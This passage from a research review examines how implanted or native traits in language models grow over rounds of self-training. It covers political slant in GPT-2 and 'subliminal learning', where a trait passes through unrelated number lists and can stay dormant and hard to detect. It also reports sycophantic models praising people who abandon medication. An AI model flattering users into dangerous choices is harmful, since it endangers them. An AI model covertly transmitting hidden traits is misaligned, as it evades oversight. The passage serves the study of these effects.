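When traits grew stronger in the supervised and document runs, the models' writing usually got worse. Models that expressed hopelessness fell into loops of apology, and a misaligned model produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because an incoherent model's views are unlikely to spread unnoticed.

Ordinary perplexity can miss the damage, since repetitive text is easy to predict from what comes before it. The researchers therefore also computed perplexity on short slices with the earlier text removed.

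Traits can strengthen without an obvious loss of coherence. Models with amplified sycophancy still wrote fluently. When asked about stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, they praised the person's courage and never advised against the plan. Under continual DPO, the judge's coherence scores also mostly stayed high, although in one example sentences became much shorter by the fourth round.

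The branching factor rose as the lucky trait grew under continual DPO, so the growth was not a collapse onto one answer. Coherence fell sharply in three runs, each time after the second or third round. A developer who watched only for that drop would have missed the trait's growth in the runs that still read well.

### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied a political slant that they had not deliberately introduced. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model rewrite the articles and trained the next model on the rewritten versions, continuing for ten rounds. They measured the slant of each text with a separate classifier trained on other articles from the same collection.

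GPT-2 already leaned right before the experiment began, when the classifier labelled 46.8 percent of its articles right-leaning, 47.9 percent centrist and only about 5 percent left-leaning. The right-leaning share was 53.7 percent after fine-tuning on the balanced human articles. It rose to 67.6 percent by the sixth round of training on model-written text, then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at roughly a third, so left-leaning articles had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

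Wang, Wu and colleagues used deterministic generation, most likely greedy decoding, to make their results reproducible. They prompted GPT-2 with the headline or a 64-token block of the original article, generated the next 64 tokens, and joined these pieces into a new article. In one example, the original's "undocumented immigrant" became "illegal immigrants" in every version from the first fine-tuned model onwards. Greedy decoding would produce this result if "illegal immigrants" were even slightly more probable, though one article can't establish that it was the cause.

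Greedy decoding can't explain the whole rise, however. The 53.7 percent share was already measured on deterministic output. A successor that reproduced this text perfectly would have kept the share at 53.7 percent, so imperfect training must have raised it further. GPT-2's starting weights could explain the loss of left-leaning text, which was rare in its output from the beginning, but they don't so easily explain a right-leaning share 20 points above its original level.

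The articles became steadily less coherent and were largely nonsense by the tenth round, even though perplexity kept improving. A classifier trained on real journalism may be unreliable on such text, so the early rounds are better evidence of a change in slant than the late ones.

### Did the mitigations work?

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried three remedies: overfitting, preservation (keeping some real articles in each round) and accumulation (keeping the earlier data sets). In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they reported that preservation and accumulation both effectively reduced the bias and the loss of quality. In a May 2025 revision, they reported that preservation worked when the loop began with balanced articles but failed to stop the bias when it began with only centrist articles. In the version published in December 2025, they concluded that bias can keep growing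 even when a remedy has controlled model collapse.

Preserving centrist articles may have failed because human data pull a model towards the rate in those data, as in the equation for greedy decoding with a human share. If the preserved articles are all centrist, they pull the model towards the centre, which adds to the bias that was already growing. A developer who wants balance therefore has to preserve balanced data.

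Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that bias and collapse have separate causes, because largely different neurons track each. This evidence is rather weak, since they tested 9,216 neurons at a 5 percent significance threshold. About 460 would pass each test by chance, and two such sets would hardly overlap. Their simulations are more persuasive, because bias grew even without sampling error, as expected if learning is consistently biased.

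### Why the results differ

The table compares the supervised experiments of Roe and colleagues with the two studies of biases that models already had.

| | Roe and colleagues | Wang, Wu and colleagues | Proskurina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Implanted | Already present | Already present |
| Model size (parameters) | 4 and 70 billion | About 0.1 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Texts per round | About 30 to 1,000 | 1,518 | 27,752 |
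| Decoding of training text | Not stated | Deterministic | T = 0.9 |
| Usual result | Steady or fading | Right-leaning share rose from 53.7% to 67.6% | Gender gap rose from 13.18 to 17.92 with restarts |

The disagreement is partly about how to define amplification. The right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points, which a 15-point threshold would have classed as no amplification. The two scales measure different things, but a change of that size in a model's politics would matter to most people.

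Model size is hard to rule out as an explanation, because both studies that found growth used smaller models than Roe and colleagues did. Within their own experiments, though, hopelessness grew in both the 4-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, so size did not determine whether it grew in that range.

Roe and colleagues saw growth mainly when data were scarce, whereas the other two studies saw it with far more data. The cause was probably chance in the small data sets and a consistent bias in the large ones.

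Restarting from the original weights tends to weaken an implanted trait, whereas a native bias is already in those weights. This difference in origin explains why native biases last, but not why they grew beyond their original level. The gender gap, for example, rose from 10.32 in the pretrained model to 13.18 after training on human biographies. Nearly half of each training biography was also still human-written, because the model completed real openings.

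The decoding rule and the learner's own bias remain as possible explanations. Both studies of native bias used decoding that favours probable words, which would enlarge an existing majority. A theorem covered earlier predicts that the learner's own bias would also cause growth if the learner always chooses the most probable hypothesis. Neither study included a run with full sampling, which could have separated the two explanations.

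### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that doesn't show it, and called the effect subliminal learning. All of the experiments above assume that the text has to show the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes and repeats the 2025 procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and the teacher continues lists of random numbers at temperature 1. A filter removes everything except properly formatted numbers. A student with the same original weights as the teacher trains on 10,000 of these lists and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

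The students often pick up the preference. In a version with politicians, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to admire Donald Trump named him in 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For the panda, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. The effect varied a good deal across animals and models, however. Some animals became less popular after training, and Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect.

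Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an explanation that bears directly on decoding. For each text r, they calculate a preference gap,

G(r) = log P(r | owl prompt) − log P(r | neutral prompt).

A positive gap means that the text is more probable from a model that loves owls. If the teacher samples from its full distribution under the owl prompt, the average gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. The texts therefore favour the trait on average, even though none mentions it. Each text has a small and unreliable effect on the student. Across four combinations of model and trait, the correlation between a text's gap and the change after one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues grouped texts by gap and trained for 200 steps, the correlation between gap and total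 drift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

### Would greedy decoding block the signal?

Full sampling guarantees a positive average gap, but greedy decoding can strengthen or reverse the signal. Suppose the owl-loving teacher's next digit is 4 with probability 60 percent and 7 with probability 40 percent. If these probabilities are swapped under the neutral prompt, the average gap is 0.08 under full sampling. Greedy decoding always writes 4, which gives a gap of 0.41, five times as large. If the neutral probabilities are instead 70 percent for 4 and 30 percent for 7, greedy decoding writes 4 under both prompts. The average gap is then 0.02 under full sampling and −0.15 under greedy decoding, so the greedy text points slightly away from owls.

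In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's temperature and found that a preference for cats passed to the student best under greedy decoding, while a preference for eagles passed better at higher temperatures. They hypothesize that when the teacher is confident about a digit that another model wouldn't choose, it produces that digit every time under greedy decoding. When the difference is spread over several digits, they expect sampling to reveal what greedy decoding hides.

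Two other accounts concern which tokens carry the signal. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the few positions where the teacher's prediction differs from that of a model without the trait, and that excluding those tokens from the training loss eliminated the effect. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also raises the probability of an unrelated number such as "087". If the entangled numbers are improbable, truncation might weaken the signal by removing them.

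The closest evidence on truncation comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which trained a small student on its teacher's token probabilities and restricted the loss to the teacher's top K tokens at each position. Keeping fewer tokens could increase the transfer from teacher to student. With K = 10, much of the effect came from animal words that had entered the teacher's top ten, and removing those words from the loss drastically reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. The experiment truncated the training targets rather than the sampling, so a student that sees only top-k sampled text might respond differently.

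A developer can't rely on a decoding rule to remove hidden traits, and the training method seems to matter more. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on of limited "rank", or capacity. In Nief and colleagues' runs, the cat preference rose from 9.5 to 39 percent at rank 8, fell to about 1 percent at rank 128, and did not appear when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training. Liu and colleagues penalised movement in the direction of a known trait during training. This cut the transfer of malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, but the developer must already know which trait to look for.

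### Ten rounds of numbers

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share their original weights, as they normally do in a self-training loop. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for ten rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue number lists at temperature 1. Each new model started from the original weights and trained on numbers generated by the previous model.

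The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about animals. The next models mentioned them in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth models in 21.1 percent. After the first step, each round kept about 90 percent of the previous round's rate on average. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. With full sampling and restarts, the trait decayed slowly here, much like the implanted traits that Roe and colleagues studied. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers in those chains produced many usable lists, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

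The result also depended on the default system prompt. Without it, the tenth models stopped mentioning owls altogether. Yet their activations were still shifted in the direction that separated the owl-loving teachers from the original model. Adding a tenth model's shift to the original model's activations made the original model mention owls, even without the system prompt. A trait that never appears on one set of prompts may therefore be dormant.

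Decoding also affects the measurement. Vo and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0.8, with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, which could hide an animal the model would name only occasionally. They then repeated the test at temperature 1 without the system prompt, a basic check that few studies make, and still found no owls.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies both varied the decoding rule and followed a value over several rounds. Nief and colleagues varied the temperature and measured a preference, but for only one round of training on numbers. Proskurina and colleagues followed a bias for five rounds, but at a single temperature.

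A suitable experiment would vary the decoding rule, the origin of the trait and the starting weights in all combinations. It would also need to measure both a common and a less common behaviour, because a low temperature may make one more frequent and the other less so.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Full sampling; T = 0.8; nucleus sampling with p = 0.95; greedy |
| Origin of the trait | Native; implanted at the same rate |
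| Starting rate | About 60%; about 20% |
| Starting weights | Restart; continual |

This makes 32 combinations. Each round could use 2,000 different prompts with one answer to each, so that greedy decoding has as many distinct examples as the other rules. With 2,000 answers, chance alone gives the 60/40 model a standard deviation of about 3.5 points after ten rounds. If randomness in training and measurement raises this to 5 points, detecting a five-point difference between two rules four times out of five, at the 5 percent significance level, would take 16 independent chains per combination. A ten-point difference would take four. With 30 answers per round, as in some of Roe and colleagues' runs, chance alone would raise the number of chains needed to detect a five-point difference to more than 400 per combination.

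The effect may be smaller than five points. If a model absorbed all the sharpening at T = 0.8, candour would go from 60 to 98 percent in ten rounds. If it absorbed about a tenth, roughly as in Potraghloo and colleagues' distillation run, candour would reach only 62 percent, and detecting the change would take about 75 chains per combination. Running a single round from the same model under all four rules first would take little compute and give an estimate of the fraction absorbed.

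Results depended heavily on the seed model in the reruns by Roe and colleagues, so researchers should prepare several seed models, confirm that each has the trait, and run every decoding rule from each of them. They should measure all the models with full sampling, whatever rule produced the training data. They could also train all the weights in a smaller set of chains, to check that the findings don't depend on LoRA.

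If native traits grew at T = 0.8 but stayed level under full sampling, the decoding rule would be responsible. If they grew equally under both, the learner would be the cause. If implanted traits faded under every decoding rule with restarts, whether a trait is native or implanted would explain most of the contrast between the existing studies.

With 16 chains per combination and ten rounds per chain, the experiment needs 5,120 fine-tuning runs. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments for their paper, each taking just under an hour on a single GPU. Generating advice takes longer than generating lists of numbers, but a university group could still run the missing experiment.
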